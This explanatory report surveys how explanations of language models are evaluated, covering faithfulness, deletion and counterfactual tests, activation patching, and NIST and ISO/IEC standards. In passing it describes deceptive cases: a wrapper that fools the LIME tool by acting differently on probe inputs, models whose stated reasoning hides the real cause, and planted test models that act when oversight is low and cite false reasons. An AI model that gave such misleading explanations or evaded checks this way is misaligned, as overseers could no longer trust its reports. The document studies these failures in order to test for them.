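# How the interpretability and explainability of large language models can be evaluated

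## What counts as an explanation of a language model, and what it can be tested for

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting which piece of text comes next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. An explanation of a model is any statement, highlight or diagram that someone offers as an account of why the model produced an output or how it works. Explainability is the extent to which a person can get such an account of a system's behaviour. Interpretability is the extent to which anyone can understand the model's internal workings, and the word also refers to research into those workings. Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues (2025) note in *Explainability of Large Language Models* that some researchers treat the two words as synonyms and others do not. NIST, the US standards institute, has its own definitions.

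### From text to the next token

The model first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. These lists pass through a stack of layers. In each layer an operation called attention moves information between positions in the text, so that the numbers for "bank" come out differently after "river" than after "loan". Atakishiyev and colleagues give the standard formula:

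softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

The layer multiplies each token's list by three learned matrices to get the token's query, key and value (the rows of Q, K and V; d is the length of a query). Multiplying one token's query with the other tokens' keys gives a score for each of those tokens. The softmax function turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and the token's new numbers are the weighted sum of the values. After the last layer, the model converts the numbers at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The program picks one token, adds it to the text and starts again. The model's activations are the numbers it computes while processing a particular text.

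The matrices consist of parameters, which stay the same for every text. Developers design the procedure that sets the parameters' values but don't choose the values themselves. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* (2025) describes how researchers start with random values and have the model predict the next word in a huge body of text. After each prediction, an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the correct word slightly more likely, and this happens trillions of times. Anthropic writes in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) that the strategies its models learn "arrive inscrutable to us, the model's developers".

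A developer can read every parameter of a model and record every activation, and still cannot predict what the model will do with a new prompt. One obstacle is the quantity of numbers. SBS's *City-Sized Minds* (2026) estimates that the parameters of a 200-billion-parameter model, printed in ordinary type, would cover about 46 square miles. A smaller model would not be much easier to understand, because the individual numbers do not correspond to ideas. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) reviews many studies in which single neurons responded to several unrelated things. A model may also use a method that no person would think of using. One small model learned a kind of clock arithmetic using Fourier transforms, which its investigators recognised only in retrospect. A full record of a model's arithmetic would be accurate, but it would not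 help anyone understand the model. An explanation has to leave out nearly all of that record, and it can leave out things that matter.

### Four kinds of explanation

A hypothetical example illustrates the differences between the kinds of explanation. A lender uses a language model to screen loan applications. The model declines one applicant and gives the reason that her income is too low. A clerk then changes only the postcode on the form, and the model approves the loan.

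Input attributions are claims about which parts of the input mattered to the output. A method usually scores each token for its importance and colours the text by score, producing a highlight or heat-map. Some methods compute the score by deleting or masking the token and measuring how the output changes, while others calculate how sensitive the output is to small changes in the numbers that represent the token. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) also describes highlights that score pairs of words or phrases, for cases where neither matters without the other.

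A self-explanation is the model's own written account of why it gave an answer. The model generates it by the same next-token process that generated the answer, and *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) argues that this process has no access to information about how the prediction came about. A chain of thought is the reasoning text a model writes before its final answer. The model predicts the answer partly from this text, so the text can be a cause of the answer, which an account written afterwards cannot be. The answer may also have causes that the chain of thought leaves out.

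A circuit is a subset of a model's components that researchers claim carries out a particular task. To find one, they treat the network as a graph, with components as nodes and the connections between them as edges, and look for the part that performs the task.

Feature descriptions concern what an internal state represents. A feature is a direction or unit in the activations that a researcher takes to stand for a concept. To find features, researchers often train a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few features. It is trained only to do this accurately. A person or another model then labels each feature by reading the texts on which it is most active and writing down what they have in common. Natural language autoencoders, a newer tool, turn an activation directly into English sentences. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders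 Identify Without Explaining*, object that a sentence can carry enough information to pick out an activation and still be wrong about what the activation does. Sharkey and colleagues draw a related distinction, for all such descriptions, between what makes a component active and what happens once it is active, and hold that a good description covers both.

Applied to the declined loan, the four kinds come out as quite different claims, and different observations would count against them.

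| Kind of explanation | What it might claim about the declined loan | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Input attribution | The income figure mattered most | Changing the income figure never changes the decision |
| Self-explanation | The model declined the loan because her income was too low | Changing the postcode alone reverses the decision |
| Circuit | A certain group of components carries the postcode's influence to the decision | Giving those components the activations from another postcode changes nothing |
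| Feature description | A certain direction in the activations stands for "poor neighbourhood" | The direction is just as active on texts about cookery |

Other surveys sort the field differently. Atakishiyev and colleagues use only two categories, explanations of single outputs and the study of mechanisms. Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, include methods that trace an output to particular training examples. These methods concern how training shaped the model and fall outside the four kinds here. The four kinds also overlap, since many recent circuit diagrams use features as nodes.

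### Faithfulness, plausibility and usefulness

Much of the vocabulary for judging explanations goes back to *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), an opinion piece on natural language processing (NLP) that criticised researchers for conflating two properties. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation seems to a person, whether or not it is true of the model. Faithfulness is how accurately the explanation reflects what caused the model's behaviour. The terms are older (Jacovi and Goldberg trace "faithful interpretability" to 1985), but later work, including Sun's thesis, cites their paper for the distinction. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge believes reflects the model's reasoning. They write that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case here,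 because it has legal consequences.

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) breaks faithfulness down into four conditions that can be checked. Each step of the explanation should be causally relevant, so if negating a step leaves the answer unchanged, that step fails the test. The answer should depend on the steps and not on something else. The explanation should be complete, which means disclosing every critical cause but not necessarily every internal computation. It should also be sound, which means that the reasoning meets the standards of the subject. The paper calls the four conditions jointly necessary but says elsewhere that soundness is not a strict requirement. The looser reading is surely better, since an explanation can accurately describe bad reasoning.

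A third property is usefulness, meaning how much better someone does a task with the explanation than without it. Sun calls this utility, and Herrewijnen and colleagues write about "actionability".

The loan example shows how plausibility, faithfulness and usefulness can differ. "Income too low" is plausible because lenders often turn people down for that reason. It is unfaithful, at least by omission, because the postcode was a cause and the written reason leaves it out. Income may also have played a part, which the clerk could test by restoring the old postcode and raising the income. Whether the reason is useful depends on who is using it and for what. If income made no difference, an applicant who spends a year earning more and reapplies from the same address will be no more likely to get the loan. But an officer checking for typing errors might read "income too low", look at the income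 field and find a missing zero. The explanation would then have helped the officer without describing why the model declined the loan. The loan example is invented, but *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) found synthetic loan applications where adding one sentence about religion reversed a model's decision, while the model's reasoning cited only the applicant's debts and income.

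Jacovi and Goldberg give a purer example of an explanation that is useful but unfaithful. Their hypothetical system highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, even though, by design, no highlight truthfully shows what the model relied on. Herrewijnen and colleagues seem to think that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. They also recommend, a little at odds with this, that people treat a model's stated reasons as arguments to weigh and not as reports of how it decided. Both positions can be right, depending on the task. Someone who wants to change or contest the model's decision needs to know its real cause, but a signal unrelated to that cause may be enough for someone who only wants to know whether the answer is right.

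### The missing right answer

Explanations can't be checked against known correct answers, the way a developer can check a spam filter against emails that people have sorted by hand. The lender holds every parameter and can record every activation, but still can't look up why the application failed. According to Sun, every test of faithfulness is a proxy that rests on assumptions, because nobody can directly observe the model's decision process.

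Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful, because if they understood the model, they would not need the explanation. Loan officers asked to choose between "income" and "postcode" as the explanation for a decision might well pick income, even if the model used postcode. Comparing an explanation with one that a person wrote measures plausibility rather than faithfulness. A test also should not reward an explanation for pointing towards the correct answer to the task, because a model's mistakes need explaining too. Specialists can also be misled by plausible explanations. Sharkey and colleagues list several "interpretability illusions", convincing readings of a model's internals that later turned out to be false, and say that the field has often mistaken hypotheses for conclusions.

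So what do the tests assume? Jacovi and Goldberg found three assumptions behind the methods in use in 2020:

- Two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way.
- On similar inputs, a model makes similar decisions if and only if its reasoning is similar.
- Some parts of the input matter more than others, and each contributes independently of the rest.

All three are unreliable for language models. Two lenders' models could make the same decision about every past applicant, one using the postcode and the other the name of the applicant's school, and comparing those decisions would not reveal the difference. Herrewijnen and colleagues add that a model can answer the same prompt differently on different runs, that a missing comma can change its answer, and that it may still predict a review's sentiment after every word expressing that sentiment is removed.

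Jacovi and Goldberg argue that an explanation only approximates a model, so a determined critic can always find an input on which the two disagree. They want researchers to measure how faithful a method is, for which models and tasks and on which inputs, instead of judging it simply faithful or unfaithful. Researchers have been slow to agree on how to do this. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) still lists the lack of accepted metrics for faithfulness, completeness and usefulness among the main problems in the study of model internals.

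### Four ways round it

A counterfactual is a changed version of an input, such as the form with the new postcode, which researchers use to test whether the output changes too. Outsiders can use this method because it needs no access to the model's internals. The test must be repeated because outputs vary easily. Arcuschin and colleagues ran thousands of pairs of loan applications and checked whether decisions reversed in one direction more often than the other. A single edit may also alter more than it seems to. A postcode carries information about wealth and ethnicity, and the clerk's experiment cannot show which of these the model responded to.

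Researchers can also change a model's internals. An intervention is a deliberate change to an input or an activation, made to see what it causes. Sharkey and colleagues describe the basic method, activation patching, in which a researcher records a component's activations on the prompt "the capital of Italy is" and inserts them while the model processes "the capital of France is". If the output shifts from Paris towards Rome, that component carries something that distinguishes the two prompts. The test cannot detect what the prompts share, such as the fact that the answer is a city. Šekrst and Geld's model of good practice is an experiment in which Anthropic researchers asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, replaced an internal feature labelled "Texas" with one for California, and got the answer Sacramento. If the label had been wrong, the swap would probably have failed.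 A null result is harder to interpret, because networks often contain redundant components. Quanta Magazine reports cases where researchers switched off one component and others took over its function.

A third option is to test the explanation on a model whose workings are known because researchers built them in. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, trained 720 small models to answer yes or no according to randomly drawn rules. In their illustration, a model answers yes when oversight is low, logging is off and estimated risk exceeds 70. One version learns to give those three facts as its reasons. Another makes the same decisions but learns to cite the user's lack of authorisation, a complex request and a low trust score. Because the real rule is known, researchers can check whether a tool finds it or reports the false one. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language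 Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, do something similar with 84 partly artificial circuits and notes on what 163 of their components do. A lender could train a model to decide on postcode but write about income, then see which tools detect the mismatch. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that they gave up some realism for control, and that their setting is a favourable one. A tool that fails there is unlikely to manage a harder case, but a success doesn't show how the tool would do on a model without a planted rule.

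The remaining way to test an explanation is to measure whether it helps someone. Testers give it to some people or AI systems, withhold it from others, and compare how well they do at a task such as spotting the model's errors, repairing the model, or predicting its outputs on new inputs. How well an observer can predict a model's outputs, with or without an explanation, is called simulatability. It is convenient to test because predictions can be checked against the model's actual outputs even when the causes of those outputs are unknown. A fair test also compares the explanation with a strong alternative. Sharkey and colleagues propose that an interpretability tool should beat the best alternative method on a realistic task that its makers did not choose to favor it, and they report that tools had not consistently done so. Even a clear gain would be direct evidence of usefulness but only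 indirect evidence of faithfulness, because highlights that fall on random words when the model is right and on punctuation when it is wrong would also pass some of these tests.

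## What risk-management standards say about explanations

An organisation that buys a language model may have no means of testing the vendor's explanations, so it may ask instead whether the product follows a recognised standard. How much the buyer learns from the answer depends on how the standard defines its terms, what it calls for, and whether it includes a test that an explanation could fail. For instance, some of the definitions below would accept "income too low" as a good explanation in the loan example, even though the model rejected the applicant at least partly because of her postcode.

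### NIST's four principles

In *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (NIST IR 8312), Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021) proposed four properties for AI systems that have to be explainable, while accepting that some systems need no explanations. The report was published by NIST, a measurement institute, and presents the principles as a first step towards measuring the quality of explanations.

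- Explanation: the system delivers or contains evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes.
- Meaningful: the people who are supposed to receive the explanation understand it.
- Explanation accuracy: the explanation correctly reflects the reason for an output, or the system's process, or both.
- Knowledge limits: the system operates only under the conditions its designers intended, and only when it is confident enough in its output.

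The first principle requires a system to supply an explanation, but the explanation doesn't have to be correct or intelligible. "Income too low" meets this principle and also the second, since any applicant would understand it. Only the third principle, which requires accuracy, rules it out when income was not the actual reason.

Explanation accuracy is close to what researchers call faithfulness, but an explanation can also qualify by accurately describing the system's "process". Phillips and colleagues use that word for the procedures, design and workflow behind a system, including its documentation and information about its data. A vendor that accurately describes how it built and documented its loan model could therefore claim explanation accuracy without telling applicants why the model declined them.

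The report separates explanation accuracy from decision accuracy, which is whether the system's judgement is correct. If the declined applicant would have defaulted, the decision was accurate even though the explanation was wrong about what produced it. A model might also decline someone wrongly but correctly identify the postcode as the reason. In 2021 researchers already had standard measures of decision accuracy but were still developing measures of explanation accuracy. A vendor's benchmark scores are evidence about a model's answers, so a buyer can't infer from them that its explanations are true.

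Accuracy and meaningfulness can conflict, because a full account of a model's processing may be accurate but useless to a layperson. Phillips and colleagues give the example of an American weather alert, "Tornado Warning: Take Action!", which is clear and quick to read but leaves out why the forecasters issued it. They conclude that measures of explanation accuracy should be flexible about detail. That flexibility suits tornado warnings, but it gives an assessor no way to tell a harmless simplification from an omission that matters. A lender could defend "income too low" as a summary of its reasons for refusing a loan, even if it left out something important. The report cites an earlier proposal by Gilpin and colleagues that simplification must not obscure a system's key limitations. This requirement would help, but it isn't part of the principle.

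The principle of knowledge limits concerns questions that a system should decline to answer. "Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence" gives the example of a program that identifies birds. Given a picture of an apple, the program should report that it can't find a bird. If a picture of a bird is so blurred that the program's confidence falls below an internal threshold, it should report that the image is too poor to identify the species. The principle is harder to apply to a general-purpose language model, which has no domain as clear as birds. The paper identifies little work on evaluating knowledge limits and leaves the subject out of its section on evaluation.

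That section surveys published experiments but doesn't prescribe a procedure. To measure whether explanations are meaningful, some researchers had people predict a model's output on a new or slightly changed input. Others gave people a task, such as spotting fake hotel reviews, with and without explanations, or collected satisfaction ratings, or measured how complex the model was. In one experiment with house prices, people predicted a model's output better when they saw less of its workings, perhaps because the fuller version overloaded them. Satisfaction ratings mostly measure plausibility, the hotel-review task measures usefulness, and predicting the output measures simulatability. An explanation could do well on one and badly on another, and the principle doesn't specify which should count.

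Phillips and colleagues describe three main ways to evaluate an explanation's accuracy. One is to derive predictions from the explanation and count how often they match the system's outputs. Another is to have people inspect the explanations and apply "sanity checks", but Jacovi and Goldberg object that people can't tell by looking whether an explanation is faithful. The third is to alter the parts of the input that the explanation marks as important and measure how much the output changes. Samek and colleagues, for instance, gradually deleted the most important pixels from images and tracked the change in the classifier's score.

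The report also covers ways of deceiving explanation tools. LIME, a popular tool, queries a model on many inputs close to the one being explained and fits a simpler model to the outputs. Slack and colleagues built a wrapper around a classifier. The wrapper kept the classifier's decisions on real data but changed them on slightly perturbed inputs, so LIME described behaviour that real users would never encounter. A dishonest lender could do the same, using postcode to decide real applications and income to decide LIME's artificial ones. LIME would then indicate that income mattered, and testing this explanation on more artificial applications would appear to confirm it.

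Phillips and colleagues set no threshold for any of this, but they suggest using how well people explain their own decisions as a baseline. That baseline is low, so requiring a model to explain itself as accurately as a loan officer does would not demand much. In studies of "choice blindness", people gave reasons for choices they had never made. People are also wrong about which facial features they use to recognise someone.

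The report predates ChatGPT by more than a year and reports no known system that could explain itself in a two-way conversation. Chatbots now do this routinely. Users can ask follow-up questions, which may make the explanation more meaningful, but the answers can be as unfaithful as the original explanation.

### The risk management framework and its playbook

NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023) describes the AI Risk Management Framework as voluntary and meant for organisations of any size in any sector. The framework names seven characteristics of trustworthy AI, one of which is to be "explainable and interpretable".

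*AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), the third section of NIST's framework, defines explainability as "a representation of the mechanisms underlying AI systems' operation" and interpretability as "the meaning of AI systems' output in the context of their designed functional purposes". These definitions nearly reverse the usage of researchers who study model internals. A circuit diagram, which those researchers would file under interpretability, falls under explainability in NIST's terms, while a reason such as "income too low" falls under interpretability. So a vendor that advertises an "interpretable" model may mean that researchers have mapped some of its components, or only that the model prints a reason beside each answer.

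NIST also says that transparency can answer what happened in the system, explainability can answer how the system made a decision, and interpretability can answer why it made that decision and what the decision means to the user. "How" and "why" are hard to separate in the loan example because the postcode's influence belongs in both answers. The framework refers readers to the four principles and to another NIST report, in which David Broniatowski argued on psychological grounds that explainability and interpretability are distinct requirements.

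According to NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, an organisation can often address risks to interpretability by describing why the system made a particular prediction. The section doesn't require the description to be true. NIST had published a separate principle requiring this two years earlier, but didn't include it in the framework's definitions.

The practical half of the framework has four functions (govern, map, measure and manage), which NIST's *AI RMF 1.0* divides into numbered outcomes. Under MEASURE 2.9, which covers explanations, the organisation explains, validates and documents the model, and interprets its output in context. NIST leaves the choice of metrics and thresholds to human judgement. Under MEASURE 1.1, the organisation properly documents the risks and characteristics it will not or cannot measure. An organisation could therefore state that it has no way to test its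 model's explanations and still be following the framework. That would be more honest than inventing a score, but it means that following the framework is not evidence that anyone has tested an explanation.

In the online playbook, NIST's *Measure* suggests more concrete actions for MEASURE 2.9. One is to explain a system by several methods and test the explanations for fidelity, consistency, robustness and interpretability, since they may not summarise a complex system accurately. Others are to test the explanations for ambiguity, interactivity and resistance to manipulation, to test them with the people who will use them, and to check for changes in the model over time.

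The list neither defines these properties nor gives a procedure for measuring them. "Fidelity" might mean that an explanation predicts a model's outputs or that it names their causes, and the wrapper that deceives LIME shows that an explanation can do one without the other. NIST also suggests asking users and affected people, before deployment, whether the explanations are accurate, clear and understandable. They can judge clarity but not accuracy, for the reason that Jacovi and Goldberg gave. The playbook's reading list for MEASURE 2.9 includes a 2020 paper by Buçinca and colleagues, *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems*.

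One suggested action is to use models that people can read directly, such as decision trees, wherever possible, which would spare some organisations the problem altogether. The lender might well be able to score its applications with a small decision tree. Phillips and colleagues report that some researchers expect such models to be less accurate, but Cynthia Rudin argues that in many cases they needn't be. The advice doesn't help anyone whose task needs a language model.

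One suggestion in the playbook could expose the lender's use of postcodes, but it appears under fairness. NIST recommends looking for inputs that can stand in for membership of a demographic group, and gives ZIP code as one of two examples. An organisation that followed this advice might find the problem without testing any explanations.

### The generative AI profile and the revision

In July 2024 NIST added a profile for generative AI, numbered AI 600-1, which adapts the framework to systems that produce text, images and the like. One of its actions is to apply explanation techniques as part of continuous improvement. The examples are:

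- analysis of embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for pieces of text inside a model
- distillation, which means training a smaller model to imitate the larger one
- gradient-based attributions, which measure how sensitive the output is to each part of the input
- occlusion, which means removing words and observing the effect
- counterfactual prompts
- word clouds

*Apply and document ML explanation results such as Analysis of embeddings*, an entry in myctrl.tools' online catalogue of compliance controls, reproduces a second action, MS-2.9-001, which is to apply nearly the same techniques and document the results. Counterfactual prompts and occlusion suit language models well, so the profile is more practical for them than the framework is. But neither action includes a check on whether the explanations these techniques produce are right. A word cloud shows which words are frequent,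 which may have little to do with what caused an output. Neither list of examples includes the model's own stated reasons, which are the explanation chatbot users see most often.

NIST warns in the profile that existing pre-deployment tests for generative AI may be inadequate or may not match the conditions in which people will use the system. Models' sensitivity to prompt wording probably makes this mismatch worse. The same caution should apply to explanations. A method that gives accurate highlights on a benchmark's tidy questions may fail on a loan form full of abbreviations and typos.

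NIST is revising the framework and will then update the playbook, according to a notice on its web pages in the summer of 2026. NIST reports that the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed it to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. None of these topics directly concerns explanations. NIST's topic page *Super intelligence*, created in 2017 and last modified on 30 September 2026, still lists the framework, along with a concept note for a profile on critical infrastructure, so the 2023 definitions stand for now.

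### ISO/IEC TS 6254

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) have a technical specification on explainability and interpretability, TS 6254:2025. The March 2025 draft of ISO/IEC's *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability of machine learning (ML) models* (2025), which warns that its text may change, is mainly a catalogue of methods with guidance on where they apply. It criticises the field's inconsistent use of terms and adopts "explainability" as an umbrella term for the property that lets a given audience understand the reasons for a system's behaviour.

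ISO/IEC recognises two sorts of reason, and an explanation may express either. A rationale identifies one or more causes that affected the system's decision process. A justification is information sufficient to choose the decision, whether or not it affected that process. If a lender's rules allow it to refuse anyone below a certain income, "income too low" is a sound justification for declining an applicant below that threshold, even if the model never used the income figure. Under this definition, an unfaithful account can be an explanation, and a system that offers only such accounts can be explainable.

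The distinction is still useful because a buyer can ask a vendor whether its explanations are rationales or justifications. A justification is enough for some purposes. For example, a clerk who wants to know whether a refusal complies with the lender's rules can check the income against the rule. But the draft's examples of what explainability is for include finding the causes of an incorrect decision and making sure that a system decided for the right reasons, both of which require a rationale.

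ISO/IEC also defines behavioural accuracy as the match between the outcomes an explanation leads to and the system's actual decisions. It can be tested, but it is weaker than faithfulness. Suppose the people in the lender's records who live in a disfavoured postcode are exactly those with low incomes. The explanation "The model declines people with low incomes" would then match every decision, even if the model used only the postcode. Changing the postcode alone, as the clerk did, would expose the error.

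The draft defines simulatability more strictly than most research on language models does. People must be able to work out the output in their heads by applying the system's criteria to the information provided. They cannot do this for a language model, and the draft says elsewhere that a structure of millions of parameters is not usually intelligible. A person can still learn to predict some of a model's answers without reproducing its calculations.

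The draft covers the objectives of ten stakeholder groups, including developers, auditors, regulators and "AI subjects", such as a loan applicant. Developers may want explanations to find and fix bugs, users may want them to decide how far to rely on a system, and service providers may want them to show that they comply with the law. A claim that a system is explainable is therefore incomplete without a stated audience and purpose.

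The draft's section on testing includes a subclause of about two pages, 7.4.2, on evaluating the "explainability component". The next subclause covers what explainability contributes to evaluating the rest of the system. Separating the two in this order makes sense, because an auditor who uses explanations to judge a model first needs to know whether the explanations are any good.

The taxonomy sorts methods by what the audience needs (its expertise, for example, and how complete or deep the explanation should be), by the form of the explanation, by technical approach and by technical constraints such as how much access to the model a method requires. There are four technical approaches:

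- empirical analysis, which includes studying a system's errors and removing parts of it
- post-hoc interpretation, which analyses a model after training
- inherently interpretable components
- designs in which the architecture or the task itself yields an explanation

In the last group, ISO/IEC lists "rationale-based processing" separately from "rationale generation as auxiliary output". This distinction resembles the one between a chain of thought and a reason written after the answer.

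An annex on concerns and limitations covers confirmation bias, over-interpretation, information overload and excessive persuasion, including how persuasion interacts with the audience's expertise. Plausible explanations especially carry these risks. For example, a loan officer who already suspects that an applicant earns too little will readily accept the explanation "income too low", and even more readily if it is better worded. The annex is informative, which in ISO's terms means it adds no requirements.

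### The European draft on transparency

CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, are drafting a standard on transparency, prEN 18229-2, that may help companies show that they comply with the EU AI Act. According to StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*, a summary from a project that supports European standards experts, the standard covers terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance for the transparency of AI systems. It is primarily for organisations in any sector that place AI systems on the market or put them into service.

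This draft is described as setting "requirements", unlike NIST's suggestions and the ISO/IEC catalogue. But its summary mentions no test and concerns transparency rather than explanation. ISO/IEC defines a system as transparent if stakeholders receive appropriate information about it, such as its limitations, design choices and data sources. A lender could publish all of that information and still give an applicant a false reason for a decision, or no reason at all.

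### The documents compared

A vendor that claims to follow one of these documents has committed itself to no more than the following.

| Document | Property asked for | Test given | Threshold given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four principles (NIST IR 8312), by Phillips and colleagues | Explanation, meaningful, explanation accuracy, knowledge limits | Surveys published tests of meaningfulness and accuracy; none for knowledge limits | None |
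| NIST framework, MEASURE 2.9 | Organisation explains, validates and documents the model and interprets output in context | None | None; left to human judgement |
| NIST playbook for MEASURE 2.9 | Fidelity, consistency, robustness, interpretability and others, all as suggestions | Names properties to test and people to consult; no procedure | None |
| NIST generative AI profile | Use of explanation techniques, as a suggestion | None in the actions on explanation techniques | None in those actions |
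| ISO/IEC TS 6254, March 2025 draft | Defines explainability as enabling an audience to comprehend reasons for behaviour; scope is descriptive | Has a subclause on evaluating the explainability component | None in the scope or definitions |
| prEN 18229-2, as StandICT.eu summarises it | Transparency | None mentioned | None mentioned |

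## Testing claims about which parts of the input mattered

A vendor could follow any of these documents without testing its highlights. A buyer who wants to test them has to use methods from research, most of which were first used on image classifiers and small text classifiers. Suppose the lender's vendor supplies a heat-map with every decision, and the one for the declined application highlights the income figure.

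### How a word gets its score

Sun groups attribution methods into families by how they compute their scores. Gradient methods measure how sensitive the output is to tiny changes in the numbers that represent a word. Integrated gradients, a popular variant, adds up these sensitivities along a path from a neutral "baseline" input to the real one. LIME fits a simpler model, a weighted sum in which each word's weight is its score. SHAP adds a word to many subsets of the other words and averages the change in the output. Some researchers use the model's attention weights as scores. When a model answers from long documents, the scores are usually for sentences or passages instead of words. Leave-one-out, the simplest method for passages, removes them one at a time and measures how much less probable the original answer becomes.

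### Deleting the highlighted words

The most common test of a highlight is to remove it and see what happens. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven English datasets, set out the version on which later work builds:

1. Run the model on the full text and record the probability of its chosen answer.
2. Take the highest-scoring words as the highlight. DeYoung and colleagues took as many as people had marked, on average, as evidence in that dataset.
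3. Delete the highlight, run the model on the rest, and record the probability of the same answer.
4. Run the model on the highlight alone and record the probability again.

Two subtractions then give the scores:

comprehensiveness = m(x)ⱼ − m(x∖r)ⱼ

sufficiency = m(x)ⱼ − m(r)ⱼ

Here x is the full text, r is the highlight, x∖r is the text without the highlight, and m(·)ⱼ is the probability the model gives its original answer, j. A good highlight has high comprehensiveness, because removing it lowers this probability a lot, and low sufficiency, because keeping only the highlight lowers it little.

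Suppose the loan model gives "decline" a probability of 0.90 on the full form, 0.85 without the income figure, and 0.55 with only the income figure. The vendor's heat-map, which highlights income, then has a comprehensiveness of 0.05 and a sufficiency of 0.35, both poor. The probability is 0.40 without the postcode and 0.80 with only the postcode, so a heat-map that highlighted the postcode would have scored 0.50 for comprehensiveness and 0.10 for sufficiency. The vendor's heat-map therefore looks wrong.

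Papers differ on whether high or low sufficiency and comprehensiveness scores are better, so readers have to check how each paper defines them. In *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026), a good method has high sufficiency and low comprehensiveness, whereas in ERASER it has low sufficiency and high comprehensiveness.

The scores also depend on how many tokens count as highlighted, so DeYoung and colleagues averaged the scores over the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent of tokens. On FEVER, a dataset of factual claims to check against evidence, LIME had an average comprehensiveness of 0.212, simple gradients 0.059 and attention 0.037. Random scores got 0.034, so attention did barely better than chance. LIME had higher comprehensiveness than attention on all seven datasets, but on five of them attention agreed better with the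 evidence that people had marked, so someone judging the heat-maps by eye would often have preferred the less faithful ones.

These experiments used classifiers, which choose from a fixed list of answers. For a model that writes free text, testers usually hold the original response fixed and recompute its log-probability (the sum of the logarithms of its tokens' probabilities) after altering the input. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) argues that such a test must specify which parts of the input testers may alter and which output quantity they re-score. These choices can determine the result. For example, if the loan model has already written "this postcode has many defaults" in its chain of thought, deleting the postcode from the form but not that sentence may leave the score unchanged.

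### Lost evidence or damaged text

The main flaw in deletion tests is that a text with missing words is unlike most of the model's training data. When the probability falls, the cause may be the lost evidence or just the broken text. The problem is worse for today's language models than for some older ones, such as BERT, which was trained to fill in masked words. Chatbots run on models trained to continue intact text, and *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh, 2024) points out that deletion gives these models unfamiliar inputs.

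In *ICE*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) measured how much the results depend on the way words are removed, using seven language models of up to 8 billion parameters. They kept the top fifth of the tokens, ranked by attention or gradients, and compared each highlight with 50 random selections of the same size. A highlight's win rate is the share of random selections it beats. They ran the comparison twice, first deleting the remaining words and then replacing them with words from other texts in the dataset. In their worked example, a highlight of "gorgeous" and "seductive" in a short film review has a win rate of 92 per cent under deletion but 68 per cent under replacement.

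For attention, switching from deletion to replacement changed whether 5 of 28 results showed any evidence of faithfulness. In the most extreme case, Llama 3.2 on a logical inference task, the win rate fell from 86.4 per cent under deletion to 42.6 per cent under replacement. But on long film reviews, the same model's win rate was higher under replacement (91.8 per cent) than under deletion (71.3 per cent).

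In 18 of 56 results under deletion, the highlights did worse than random words, which ERASER's raw scores would not have shown. Most of these results came from gradients, which often gave the highest scores to words like "a" at the start of a sentence. Comparison with random words also reduces the unnatural-input problem, because random deletions damage the text too, but it can't eliminate the problem because some deletions do more damage than others.

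Replacement has a similar weakness. It turned the example review into "gorgeous a seductive an", which has the right length but is not grammatical English. Basu and Chakraborty recommend reporting both results and treating any difference between them as uncertainty. At the least, anyone comparing two attribution methods should make the same changes to the text for both, as *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) advises.

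### What the remedies cost

One remedy is to retrain the model on texts with the highlighted words removed, so that such texts resemble its training data. DeYoung and colleagues cite one such method, ROAR, which retrains the model for each fraction of the input removed. Testing four attribution methods at five fractions would take twenty training runs, which is practical for a small classifier but not for a large language model. Retraining also produces a different model. A loan model retrained without postcodes might learn to use the name of the applicant's school instead, and the lender would learn little about the model it actually runs.

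F-Fidelity, a version that needs less computation, fine-tunes the existing model to cope with altered inputs. Basu and Chakraborty say this takes hours for each dataset, compared with minutes for their own test. They also object that it evaluates a model that has learned to understand damaged text instead of the deployed model. This objection seems right for an audit.

Replacing part of the input with natural text doesn't require changing the model. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh generate fluent counterfactuals, so the model receives ordinary text with different content. Someone has to generate and check those texts, and each replacement also adds information. Swapping one postcode for another shows how the model treats the new postcode, but not what it would do without a postcode.

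A model that knows the facts can notice even a fluent replacement. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, changed a fact, often a date, throughout the passages that a model had retrieved, and asked the question again. If the model repeated the original fact, it had answered from memory. Qwen2.5-7B did so in 4.6 per cent of usable cases when the false date was two to five years off, and in 16.3 per cent when it was 120 to 200 years off. The 14-billion-parameter version gave both dates and objected to the source in about a quarter of its records. Stronger models probably notice more such edits. The measured rates roughly halved when the researchers also changed the passages' titles, which they had at first overlooked.

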